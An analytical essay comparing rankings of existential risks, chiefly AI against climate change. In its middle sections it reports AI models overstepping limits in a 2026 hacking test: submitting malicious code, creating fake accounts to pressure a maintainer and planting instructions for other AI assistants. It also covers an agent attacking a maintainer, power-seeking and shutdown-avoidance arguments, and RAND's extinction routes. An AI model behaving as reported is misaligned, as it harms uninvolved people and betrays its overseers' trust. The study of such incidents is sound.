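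Ng's comparison is a good argument about what engineers should have been working on that year, but a weaker one against including AI in a list that covers a century. Mars would fill up slowly and visibly, whereas Yudkowsky worried that a machine might pass human ability too fast for anyone to respond. Not knowing how the machine would work is a reason to avoid a precise estimate, and Pamlin and Armstrong didn't offer one. Estimates of other risks can be extremely uncertain too. Beard and colleagues describe two estimates of the risk from laboratory research on influenza that used the same simple model and differed by a factor of more than ten million.

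### How nanotechnology lost its place

Nanotechnology was at the top of Bostrom's list in 2002. Respondents to the 2008 survey rated nanotechnology weapons as likely as superintelligent AI to cause extinction, and much more likely to kill a million people. Bostrom (2009) still thought that molecular nanotechnology might produce weapons far more destructive than nuclear or biological ones. In 2015, however, Pamlin and Armstrong put the chance of nanotechnology having an infinite impact at only 0.01%.

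The survey cannot explain the fall, because its median estimate for extinction was 5% each for AI and nanotechnology weapons. Pamlin and Armstrong cited it as a source for both technologies, but their figure for nanotechnology was 500 times lower than the survey's, and the top of their range for AI was twice as high. They had other sources on nanotechnology, but they do not explain in their chapter on probabilities why they treated the two so differently.

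Three years later, the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Challenges Annual Report 2018* (2018) listed AI and catastrophic climate change in its contents, but no longer listed nanotechnology. It added solar geoengineering, a possible remedy for climate change that would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. The Global Challenges Foundation (2023) again gave AI and climate change their own chapters in its report on 2022. Orback (2026), in *Global Catastrophic Risks report 2026*, included climate change and the military use of AI among the man-made risks. The military use of AI is a much narrower danger than superintelligence.

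The most likely reason for nanotechnology's fall is that the self-copying robots and desktop weapons factories that worried Bostrom in 2001 still existed only as designs, while AI had advanced rapidly.

Suppose someone in 2008 gave nanotechnology weapons a 50% chance of arriving by 2100 and a 10% chance of killing everyone if they did, a 5% risk of extinction overall. Cutting the chance of arrival to 5% would lower that risk to 0.5%, even though the weapons themselves would be just as dangerous. The early rankings of nanotechnology and AI depended heavily on guesses about arrival, often made by the people most excited by the technology. The median estimates for the two were equal in 2008, so they did not indicate which would advance. Estimates for climate change were less prone to this error because the warming had already begun.

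The early rankings could still be right despite the fall, since the survey's deadline is 2100 and the technology may yet arrive. The later lists may also count some of the danger under AI. Pamlin and Armstrong noted that AI could design better nanotechnology weapons and that nanotechnology could give a hostile AI more ways to gain power. If a superintelligence killed everyone with tiny self-copying robots, the disaster would fit two entries on Bostrom's 2002 list but only one, AI, on the foundation's 2018 list.

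## Toby Ord's table of 2020 and the case for ranking AI first

In March 2020 Toby Ord, a philosopher at the Future of Humanity Institute, published *The Precipice*, a book about existential risk. Pamlin and Armstrong had given AI a probability range so wide that it could rank anywhere in their table, but Ord gave each threat a single probability for the next hundred years, and AI ranked first by a wide margin.

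| Source of existential catastrophe | Chance in the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen man-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other man-made risks | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcano | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroid or comet | 1 in 1,000,000 |
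| Exploding star | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| All sources | 1 in 6 |

"Unaligned AI" means a powerful system whose goals conflict with ours. Ord's 1 in 10 estimate covers existential catastrophe, which includes both extinction and futures in which people survive but permanently lose control. For slow threats such as warming, he counted a catastrophe if its point of no return fell within the century.

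Ord's figure for AI is 100 times his figure for climate change and makes up about 60% of the total. If the threats are independent, the risks in the table combine to about 18%, close to his total of 1 in 6. He ranked AI first even though his climate figure is ten times Pamlin and Armstrong's figure for an infinite impact and covers half as many years.

### Where the figures came from

Ord estimated the figures rather than calculating them from a model. For AI, he started from a common view among experts that machines had about an even chance of outperforming people at nearly every task within the century. Together with his final figure of 10%, this implies about a one-in-five chance that such machines, once built, would take control of the future from humanity. He did not think that outcome should surprise anyone, given how hard it seemed to align the machines with human values.

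Ord looked for a way in which even extreme warming could end humanity's prospects. He found none that convinced him, but he could not rule one out. His asteroid estimate has a much firmer basis, because astronomers can count craters and track large objects near the Earth. The table presents measured frequencies and personal judgements in the same way.

Ord wrote that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. In a February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, he called them best guesses, usually rounded to the nearest factor of ten. Even if the AI figure were three times too high and the climate figure three times too low, AI would still be about 11 times as likely as climate change to cause an existential catastrophe.

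A critic who wants to reverse the order has to reject the reasoning behind the AI figure. Fodor (2020) took this approach in *Critical review of 'The Precipice'*, concentrating on AI and pandemics because Ord's claim that this century is uniquely dangerous depends on them.

### Climate change as a risk factor

Ord also treats climate change as a risk factor. A hotter world would strain governments and could make war between great powers more likely. It could also weaken the cooperation needed to control engineered diseases and AI. To measure a risk factor, he asks how far total existential risk would fall without it. He guesses that the total would fall by at least a tenth if everyone knew there would be no great-power war. A tenth of his 1 in 6 total is about 1.7 percentage points, many times the 0.1% his table gives for nuclear war.

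Ord did not estimate how much removing climate change would reduce the total risk. If it cut the total by one-fiftieth (an invented figure), the risk would fall by a third of a percentage point, more than three times the 1 in 1,000 listed for climate change. That amount is already included in the rows for war, disease and AI, so adding it to the climate row would count it twice. Whether such rankings undercount the indirect harm is a separate dispute.

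### The reassessment of 2024

Ord said in his 2024 talk that the existential risk from climate change had fallen, for two reasons. Many of the direst predictions assumed the highest of four standard emissions scenarios, and the world was by then heading for somewhere between the lower two. Scientists had also learned more about climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide. When Ord wrote the book, the IPCC gave a two-thirds chance that this was between 1.5 and 4.5 °C, which left about one chance in six that it was higher. The IPCC had since narrowed the likely range to 2.5 to 4 °C and given a 95% chance that it was below 5 °C. Ord cared most about the top of the range because much of the climate risk he estimated came from the hottest possibilities.

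People lowered the first risk by cutting emissions below what they would otherwise have been, whereas scientists discovered that the second had always been lower than they feared. Neither change concerns how much damage a given amount of warming does. A reader commenting on the forum version of *The Precipice Revisited* pointed out that the IPCC had become more pessimistic about that damage, which could cancel some of the improvement.

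Ord found the changes in AI mixed. While he was writing the book, the leading systems were game-playing agents that tried to win whatever their opponents did and had no information about human values. By 2024 the leading systems were language models, trained on a vast amount of human writing about right and wrong. They were not agents by nature, so the scenario in his book did not directly apply to them. He thought the problem was now how to make machines care about ethics rather than how to teach them about it. He welcomed the new interest from governments but worried about a race among the world's largest companies. He published no new figures because the old ones were rounded and none had changed much.

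Some of Ord's reasons for hope have weakened since. He thought the abilities of language models might level off near those of the best humans, which has not happened. He also hoped that laboratories might first build powerful systems that were not agents and use them to make agents safer. But *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, notes that people increasingly use models to carry out long tasks without supervision.

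### The argument in five steps

The case for putting AI first has five premises, each of which takes the earlier ones for granted:

1. Someone builds a superintelligence this century.
2. Its goals are badly wrong.
3. It seeks power and resists correction.
4. It defeats humanity.
5. The result is permanent.

The probability of the whole chain is the product of the probabilities of its five steps, each given the ones before it. If each is 63%, the product is about 10%, Ord's figure for AI. If each is 25%, the product is about 0.1%, his figure for climate change. Someone who accepts his climate figure therefore needs to doubt the steps quite strongly, or one of them very strongly, to rank AI below climate change.

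In 2021, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith did this kind of calculation for a similar argument with six premises and a deadline of 2070. He gave the premises probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, which multiply to about 5%, and he later raised his estimate to more than 10%. Such calculations can mislead in either direction. Anyone who divides an argument into many steps and has moderate doubts about each will get a low number, and may overlook routes that skip a step. For example, a person could use an obedient AI to attack humanity even if the second premise were false.

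David Thorstad, the philosopher who wrote *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, has criticised several of the steps. In an earlier paper, *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2025), he disputed the idea that self-improving machines would soon far surpass people. He argued that good ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out, that one slow stage of research can hold up the rest, and that huge increases in computing power have often produced only modest gains in performance.

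This objection is stronger against a sudden arrival than against arrival at some point in the century, since slow progress that produced a superintelligence in 2100 would still satisfy the first premise. But speed affects the later steps of the argument, because Yudkowsky feared that the makers would get no second chance to correct a machine's goals, and slow progress would give them many.

### Knowing what is right and doing it

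*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* gives several examples of systems that ended up with the wrong goals. One agent, rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, learned to put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys but came to treat keys as a goal in themselves, so it collected them and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone on Earth tumours to run more trials.

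Thorstad thinks we can learn little about advanced systems from such cases. Many involve very simple machines, whereas a language model has learned from text on nearly every area of human knowledge and understands morality fairly well. When he put Russell's case to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which he describes as far from the best model, it refused to infect anyone and gave sound moral reasons. He accepts that some misalignment will slip through, but he sees no existing example that comes close to the degree of misalignment the argument needs.

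This test shows only how GPT-4o answers when asked. Ord worried that a machine might know human values and not care about them. To test for that, researchers have to compare a model's answers with its behavior while it works on something else. A test that went wrong in 2026 gave them reason to do so.

That July, UK AISI gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026), the testers had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the safeguards Anthropic adds for general release. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations.

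In the worst run, the model attempted a supply-chain attack, an attack through software the target relies on. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer into accepting the code. It also planted instructions meant to trick other people's AI coding assistants. UK AISI reported that no real-world harm resulted. The model had described the people it was attacking as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise.

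Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether this was an honest mistake. They used the summary of earlier work that the model relies on during a long task, and they replaced the internet with a simulation. They then:

1. added facts to the summary which showed that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise;
2. let the model continue its task, and recorded whether it attacked;
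3. separately asked the model whether an attack would be harmful and out of bounds.

After about four added facts, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds, but even after 16 it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 samples. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where, if asked, they answered that doing so would hurt real people. This gap between answers and actions depends partly on the wording of the question, and it was clear in only three models when the question was simply whether the maintainer was real.

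Mythos 5's reasoning errors also favoured the conclusion that the victim was simulated. For example, it often concluded that the project's maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid inference, and every one that they observed supported the conclusion that the victim was simulated. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training had favoured finishing the task, though they had no details of the training and describe their evidence as indirect.

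They then ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while two models never did. Anthropic's later models did so in at most 1% of runs. This may be real progress, but these models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs it stated that its tools were returning invented results.

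Mythos 5 did these things during testing. UK AISI noted that the configurations it tested were not commercially available, and it saw no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. Anthropic (2026) describes one case outside a test. A volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a software library for drawing graphs, rejected code from an autonomous AI agent, and the agent published a personal attack on him to change his mind.

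These incidents count against Thorstad's use of GPT-4o, because they show that a model's good answer to a moral question is weak evidence of how it will behave at work. They also resemble, on a small scale, Bostrom's pi machine, which harms people as a step towards a trivial goal. But they are very far from an attempt to wipe out humanity. Mythos 5 was trying to finish an exercise, and Järviniemi and colleagues found no evidence that it had any larger aim. Deceiving a programmer does not show that a model would be willing to kill one, and nobody knows how to calculate the chance of extinction from the rate of such incidents.

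### Would it seek power?

Thorstad's 2026 paper is mainly about the third premise, which Bostrom and others defend by extending the reasoning about the pi machine to almost any goal. Thorstad separates three claims that people often conflate: that power would help many agents achieve their goals, that many agents would therefore pursue it, and that they would pursue it so far as to permanently disempower humanity. Only the last claim leads to catastrophe. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he does not rob banks, because he also cares about other people and the law.

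Alexander Turner and colleagues tried in 2021 to give the claim a mathematical basis. In a small example, an agent can let someone shut it down, or it can stay on and enter one of two rooms. If the three outcomes are worth 1, 2 and 3 to the agent, in some order, shutdown is best in two of the six possible orders and one of the rooms is best in the other four. With 99 rooms, shutdown would be best in one order out of a hundred. Turner and colleagues proved a general version for long sequences of choices. In their sense of "most", most ways of assigning values to outcomes make it better to keep options open, and therefore to avoid shutdown.

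*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* contains two good objections to drawing practical conclusions from this:

- **Training is not a lottery.** There are many more ways to hurt an old woman who is crossing the road than to help her. It does not follow that a well-brought-up person could easily have turned out to prefer hurting her. In the same way, engineers do not pick a machine's values at random from all the possible orders.
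- **Counting outcomes proves too much.** Suppose engineers replace shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most agents will tend to go there, and the danger has an easy remedy. If a clever agent would see that all of Dreamland amounts to being switched off, then the number of states was never a good guide to its behaviour.

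The theorem does not show that real machines will seek power. Defenders of the premise can reply that it doesn't require most possible machines to do so. Carlsmith's version says only that some misaligned systems would. If many companies build powerful systems and run many copies of them, a single system with too little restraint might be enough, unless the others stop it. And although training does not pick machines at random, it may still do more to teach a machine to finish tasks than to teach it restraint, which is what Järviniemi and colleagues suspect happened with Mythos 5.

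Their experiments give less support to the idea that machines resist correction. The explicit note against attacking worked in 22 of 25 samples. Nobody tried to switch the model off, so the incident provides no evidence about whether it would have resisted.

Thorstad's objections leave the premise unproven, and a reader might reasonably give it a low probability. If the reader gave it 5% and each of the other premises 63%, the product would be about 0.8%, still eight times Ord's figure for climate change.

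### RAND's attempt to find a way

The fourth premise is that a hostile superintelligence could defeat humanity. In 2025 three researchers at RAND, an American institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. They assumed that the AI was hostile and asked only whether it could succeed. They tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. The lead author, Michael Vermeer, explained the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

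| Route | Could it kill everyone? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | No plausible way | Some 12,000 warheads are too few to reach everyone or to poison all farmland |
| Engineered diseases | Possibly | A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 |
| Faster carbon dioxide warming | No | People could move, if necessary to the poles |
| Deliberate warming with stronger gases | Yes | Someone would have to make the gases in secret on a huge scale |

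Vermeer thought a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species, so the AI would have to hunt down isolated groups after a pandemic. Combining methods might work better. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's remark that a disease would not need to be as lethal if nuclear strikes then hit the surviving population centres.

The last route combines the two threats. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer's team calculated that a few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic the world makes in a year, would make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The team called this a true extinction threat and a possible refutation of the hypothesis, but said it was unclear how AI would help cause it.

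Someone compiling a list of extinction threats could put this disaster under AI or climate change. It fits more naturally under AI if an AI plans it, since the warming is then only the means. The finding does not move ordinary climate change up the ranking, because the team concluded that warming from carbon dioxide would not kill everyone even if an AI sped it up.

They also thought an AI would need four things to succeed by any of the routes: the objective of causing extinction, control over the necessary physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people, and the ability to keep operating after its human maintainers died. But Vermeer considered it plausible that someone would build a system with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

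The requirement of an objective does not rule out Bostrom's pi machine, which could adopt human extinction as a step towards more decimals.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, replied in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025). It argued that RAND had no reason to suppose a superintelligence would limit itself to three methods people had already thought of. It also argued that conquerors seldom need to kill everyone to gain control. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the country's nine million. The group argued that an AI that gained control this way could then take as long as it liked to cause extinction.

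The Dutch example is weaker evidence than the Observatory suggests. An invading army was already in the country and could enforce the surrender, while an AI would need robots or human collaborators to do the same. The general point still stands, and it matters for Ord's table because RAND studied only extinction, whereas Ord also counts a permanent loss of control. Someone could therefore accept all of RAND's findings and still agree with Ord's estimate of 1 in 10.

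In the 2026 tests, Mythos 5 showed early forms of two of RAND's four requirements when it tried to deceive people and used real online services to reach its target. It was still far from defeating anyone. In one simulated exercise described by Järviniemi and colleagues, it gave up on an attack partly because it could not get past a captcha. Mythos 5 and two other models gave such practical obstacles as their main reason for stopping, while the remaining five mostly cited the harm or the rules. Models that stop only because an attack is difficult may attack more often as their abilities improve.

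### Would it last for ever?

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* mentions two ways to dispute the final premise. The philosopher Adam Bales has distinguished several meanings of "disempowerment", some of which are much less severe than an existential catastrophe. People might hand most economic decisions to machines and go on living well. Others hold, as Greaves allows, that a future without humans need not be a catastrophe. That view could lower AI's place on a list of existential risks, but not on a list of extinction risks.

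The reply to Bales is that a machine that had taken control to pursue its own goals would have strong reason to stop people from changing those goals. Human tyrannies end when rulers die, quarrel or lose the loyalty of their armies, and a superintelligence might have none of these weaknesses. In *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* (2024), a group of leading AI researchers warned of "an irreversible loss of human control". Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, add that people could not learn from such a mistake and build better safeguards, as they can after other disasters. These arguments assume that nobody could challenge the machine's power. If several rival systems existed, or if the first to seize control made serious errors, people might regain some of the control they had lost.

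Whether humanity could recover also explains much of the gap between AI and climate change in Ord's table. People might still be able to adapt and rebuild even if a warmer climate lasted for thousands of years.

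## The dispute over whether climate change is ranked too low

Bostrom put runaway warming last of his eleven threats in 2002, and Ord gave climate change a hundredth of the probability he gave AI. Most critics who think these rankings are too low argue that people who compile such lists look for a single event that could end humanity and overlook how a hotter world could gradually weaken societies. Few claim that heat alone will kill everyone. This section still considers that possibility first, because if emissions could boil the oceans, the critics' indirect argument would be unnecessary.

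### Could emissions boil the oceans?

In a 2009 book, the NASA climate scientist James Hansen wrote that burning all the world's fossil fuels, including tar sands and shale, would make the fate of Venus a "dead certainty". Goldblatt and Watson (2012), in *The Runaway Greenhouse*, checked this against the physics, which differs from the familiar idea of warming that feeds on itself:

1. A planet's temperature is steady when it sends as much heat to space as it absorbs from the Sun. The Earth absorbs about 240 watts per square metre.
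2. A warmer surface evaporates more water, and the vapour traps heat. This makes warming worse, but a warmer planet also sends out more heat, so it finds a new balance.
3. If the air becomes hot and steamy enough, heat can escape only from its upper layers, whose temperature no longer depends on the surface. The outgoing heat then reaches a ceiling of about 300 watts.
4. A planet that absorbs more than the ceiling cannot balance its budget. It warms until the oceans have evaporated and the surface reaches about 1,100 °C, when it glows at wavelengths that steam lets through.

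Carbon dioxide makes the surface hotter for the same 240 watts per square metre of outgoing heat. It does not make the planet absorb more sunlight, so it does not bring the Earth closer to the limit on outgoing heat beyond which a runaway starts. In the models, even carbon dioxide at a hundred times the pressure of the present atmosphere does not start one. Goldblatt and Watson calculated that the Earth would have to become dark enough to absorb another 45 watts per square metre. Turning all land into ocean would add 5, and removing every low cloud would add 25.

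They still would not rule out a runaway, because clouds and humidity in a very hot atmosphere are poorly understood. They also noted that a gas might lower the ceiling if it blocked the wavelengths at which water vapour is most transparent, and that nobody had investigated this.

A year later, Goldblatt corrected part of the argument in *Low simulated radiation limit for runaway greenhouse climates* (Goldblatt, Robinson and colleagues, 2013). Using newer data on how water vapour absorbs radiation, the team lowered the ceiling to 282 watts and found that a steamy atmosphere would absorb more sunlight than they had thought. An Earth with such an atmosphere could therefore keep it under today's Sun, and a strong enough greenhouse effect could in theory produce one. They judged that human emissions were probably too small to do this. R&D World noted that their model left out clouds.

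*Increased insolation threshold for runaway greenhouse processes on Earth like planets* (2013), by Jérémy Leconte and colleagues, used a three-dimensional model and found instead that a runaway greenhouse needs more sunlight than simpler models had implied, because dry air over the subtropics lets heat escape. Clouds made a runaway easier to trigger in that model, but not enough to cancel the effect of the dry air.

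Hansen changed his mind too. In *Climate Sensitivity, Sea Level, and Atmospheric CO2* (2012), he and his colleagues found that no plausible human-made warming could start a runaway in this strict sense. But they noted that people also use the word for warming that melts ice sheets and frozen methane uncontrollably, and they considered that conceivable. John Leslie's 1996 methane scenario is closer to this looser meaning, which is still in use. *Considerations of Earth climate sensitivity based on peculiarities of planetary heat capacity* (2025) has a subtitle that calls a runaway "still possible", but the paper presents only the release of carbon from natural stores as a serious possibility.

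The "moist greenhouse" is a stable state between today's climate and a runaway greenhouse, far hotter than today, in which water vapour makes up a large part of the lower atmosphere. It cannot be ruled out in theory, but Goldblatt and Watson cite a calculation that it would take more than 10,000 parts per million of carbon dioxide, over twenty times today's level and probably more than all conventional fossil fuels could supply.

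### Heat that kills directly

People would die long before the oceans boiled. The usual measure of lethal heat is wet-bulb temperature, which reflects both heat and humidity and is read from a thermometer wrapped in damp cloth. At a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C, sweating no longer cools the body, and even a healthy person resting in the shade would die within hours.

*An adaptability limit to climate change due to heat stress* (2010), by Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber, estimates that with about 7 °C of global warming, the worst spells of heat in some regions would regularly exceed the limit to which people can adapt. At 11 or 12 °C, those regions would include the places where most people now live.

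Later laboratory work suggests that the danger starts at a lower temperature. At Pennsylvania State University, young, healthy volunteers doing light activity in humid air could not keep their body temperature steady once the wet-bulb temperature reached about 31 °C. Older people tolerate less heat. Heat waves will therefore kill many people at much lower levels of warming than Sherwood and Huber's figures suggest.

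A region can have deadly days and still be habitable if people have cooling or can leave. Even with 12 °C of warming, there would be cooler land near the poles. Heat alone could cause extinction only if warming were several times what scientists now project, so the case for ranking climate change higher rests mainly on its indirect effects.

### *Climate Endgame*

*Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, is the best-known version of that case. Luke Kemp studies societal collapse, and several of his ten co-authors are prominent climate scientists. They complained that hardly anyone had tried to find out whether climate change could cause human extinction, but they did not estimate the chance of it themselves.

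Kemp and colleagues cited text searches of IPCC reports that found the reports mention warming of at least 3 °C less often than its likelihood would justify. In a review of 2,143 papers on climate and health, only 189 had a section on extreme effects or on wider crises such as famine and war. They blamed the Paris Agreement's targets, which drew research towards 1.5 and 2 °C, and a scientific culture that prefers to err on the side of "least drama".

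"Climate Endgame" lists four routes to mass death, which are famine, extreme weather, war and diseases carried by insects and other animals. On famine, it cites an estimate that the yearly chance of maize production falling by more than a tenth in the four largest growing regions rises from 7% at 2 °C of warming to 86% at 4 °C.

The 2022 paper "Climate Endgame" is most specific about heat. About 30 million people now live where the average annual temperature is above 29 °C, mainly in the Sahara and on the Gulf coast. By 2070 the number could be around two billion. Many of them would live in states that are already fragile, some of which have nuclear weapons or laboratories that handle the most dangerous germs.

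The two billion are people who would be exposed to heat, not killed by it. The 30 million who already live in such places show that survival is possible with enough water and money. The figure also assumes fast population growth and fairly high emissions, which would bring 2.8 °C of warming by about 2070, three decades earlier than current policies would.

Kemp and colleagues want researchers to study the long-term states of a very hot Earth, the ways it could kill large numbers of people, the weak points of societies, and how these combine with other global dangers. They suggest running standard disaster scenarios through existing economic and food models, much as regulators test banks. They also ask the IPCC for a special report on catastrophic climate change.

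Their definitions would help anyone compiling a list of threats. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least a quarter of humanity and severely disrupts systems such as the food supply. An "extinction threat" is anything that contributes plausibly and significantly to the total risk of extinction, even if it isn't the final cause. They call warming of 3 °C or more by 2100 "extreme", a threshold only slightly above today's central projections.

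### The reply and the answer

Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie replied in the same journal that people should neither understate nor overstate catastrophic climate risks. They argued that scientists already studied hot futures too much. As evidence, they counted how often the IPCC's 2022 volume on impacts used the two highest-emission scenarios, which they considered implausible. Pielke's longer account, *Are we focusing too little on a climate apocalypse?*, also disputes the claim that the world is on course for as much as 3.9 °C of warming by 2100.

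Kemp, Xu and colleagues argued in *Reply to Burgess et al* that counting scenarios is a poor way to measure research on catastrophe. This seems right, because a study can use the hottest scenario to estimate wheat yields in one country without examining what would happen if several harvests failed at once. The literature can therefore contain both too many implausible emissions paths and too few studies of how societies break down, and each side had counted only one of these.

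Burgess and his co-authors have the stronger argument about emissions. Kemp and colleagues wrote that the highest-emissions scenario best matched total emissions up to then, but conceded that cheap renewable energy might change this. The outlook has since moved away from that scenario.

### The outlook in late 2026

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares countries' promises with the Paris goals every year in its Emissions Gap Report. The table's first two rows come from *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025), and the last comes from Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026), which reports on the edition of 21 October 2026.

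| Report | Warming by 2100 on current policies | If countries meet their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.1 °C | 2.6–2.8 °C |
| 2025 | 2.8 °C | 2.3–2.5 °C |
| 2026 | 2.8 °C | 2.6 °C |

A change of method accounts for 0.1 °C of the improvement in 2025. Rogelj (2026), a climate scientist at Imperial College London who worked on the latest report, attributes the worsening since then mainly to policy reversals in the United States. In the most optimistic case, in which countries also reach their net-zero targets, he puts warming at 2.1 °C.

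UNEP also no longer expects warming to be held to 1.5 °C without a substantial overshoot. According to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), even the best remaining path peaks at 1.7 to 1.8 °C and requires emissions to fall 45% by 2035. Current pledges would cut them by 11 to 15%.

Warming could exceed these figures. UNEP normally reports the level that warming has a 66% chance of staying below, so there is about a one-in-three chance of more. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) projects 2.7 °C of warming under current policies, with a range of 2.2 to 3.4 °C, and expects temperatures to keep rising after 2100. The top of that range is half a degree below the 3.9 °C that Pielke disputed, but well within what Kemp and colleagues call extreme.

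A tipping point is a threshold beyond which part of the climate system changes by itself and may not change back. Some are close, and the *Global Tipping Points Report 2025*, led by Tim Lenton, one of Kemp's co-authors, concluded that warm-water coral reefs were already crossing theirs. Climate Action Tracker warns that 1.5 °C of warming combined with deforestation could turn the Amazon into something like savannah. *Climate Endgame* cites modelling in which West Antarctica's ice begins an irreversible retreat at about 2 °C, and East Antarctica's at 6 to 9 °C, enough to raise the sea by more than 40 metres.

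Most of these changes would make the world poorer for a very long time without making it much hotter, and ice sheets take centuries or longer to melt. One possible exception is the loss of the low clouds that shade the subtropical oceans. In a simulation that Kemp and colleagues cite, these clouds break up when carbon dioxide reaches about 1,200 parts per million, nearly three times today's level, and the planet warms by about another 8 °C. Together with the warming that the carbon dioxide had already caused, this would take the Earth past Sherwood and Huber's 11 or 12 °C. Current policies would keep the world far below that concentration this century, unless natural stores released much more carbon than scientists expect.

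### Fat tails

The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that such unlikely extremes should dominate the assessment. His argument relies on fat-tailed probability distributions, in which the probability of an outcome falls only slowly as the outcome gets more extreme. If the harm grows faster than the probability falls, the worst outcomes contribute most of the expected loss.

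The climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide is one source of such a tail. The next table compares two probability curves, a bell curve and a fat-tailed power law, for the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Both have a median of 3 °C and a 1-in-20 chance of more than 5 °C, which roughly matches the IPCC's current assessment.

| Eventual warming | Bell curve | Fat-tailed curve |
|---|---|---|
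| More than 5 °C | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 |
| More than 6 °C | 1 in 150 | 1 in 45 |
| More than 8 °C | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 170 |
| More than 10 °C | 1 in 230 million | 1 in 450 |

The two curves agree fairly well over the range that scientists can test, but their probabilities of warming above 10 °C differ by a factor of about 500,000. If only warming above 10 °C could end humanity, and it had a one-in-ten chance of doing so, the risk of extinction would be about 1 in 4,500 on the fat-tailed curve and 1 in 2.3 billion on the other.

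*Climate Endgame* describes the tail of climate sensitivity as heavy and puts the chance of a sensitivity above 4.5 °C at 18%. Ord took from the IPCC a 95% chance that it is below 5 °C. The two figures are hard to reconcile, because together they imply a 13% chance that sensitivity is between 4.5 and 5 °C.

Weitzman proved that, under certain assumptions, the expected loss has no upper limit, so a society should be willing to give up almost anything to avoid it. He called this the dismal theorem. William Nordhaus, another leading climate economist, replied that the result requires both a fat tail and the assumption that the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as people approach destitution. Most people don't behave as if they believed this, since they accept tiny risks of death for ordinary benefits.

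Even without the theorem, the table shows why a low central estimate doesn't justify ignoring the extremes. It gives weaker support for ranking climate change higher, because the 1 in 4,500 is still smaller than Ord's 1 in 1,000 and other risks can have fat tails too. Weitzman named several other dangers whose worst cases might be comparable, among them "runaway computer systems". Scientists can constrain the climate's sensitivity with measurements and evidence from past climates, but nobody has equivalent data for superintelligence. Anyone who ranks climate change higher because of uncertainty should therefore probably raise AI's rank by more.

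### Lists that take one hazard at a time

*Democratising Risk*, which Carla Zoe Cremer and Kemp first circulated in 2021, had instead criticized the usual procedure of taking hazards one by one and asking whether each could kill everyone. A hazard is only one part of a risk, and *Climate Endgame* names three others: who is exposed, how vulnerable they are, and how they respond.

Earthquakes show how much the other parts matter, because ranking them by magnitude alone can put a less deadly one above a much deadlier one. In 2010 a magnitude 7.0 earthquake in Haiti killed at least 100,000 people, while a far stronger one in Chile, at magnitude 8.8, killed about 500.

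Climate change might start the chain of events by causing a drought that ruins harvests in several grain-exporting countries in the same year. Their governments might ban food exports, as governments have done in past shortages. Food prices would rise in importing countries, some governments there might fall, and neighbouring countries might fight over refugees or rivers.

Ord partly answers the complaint by treating climate change as a risk factor, but the contributions of risk factors can't be added together to get the total risk. Suppose there is a 1% chance this century of a war that ends civilisation, and that such a war can happen only if warming has made two states desperate and both have nuclear weapons. Removing either the warming or the weapons would remove the whole 1%, so each contributes 1% as a risk factor, even though the total risk is only 1%. A list of direct causes would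 attribute the full 1% to war and none of it to climate change.

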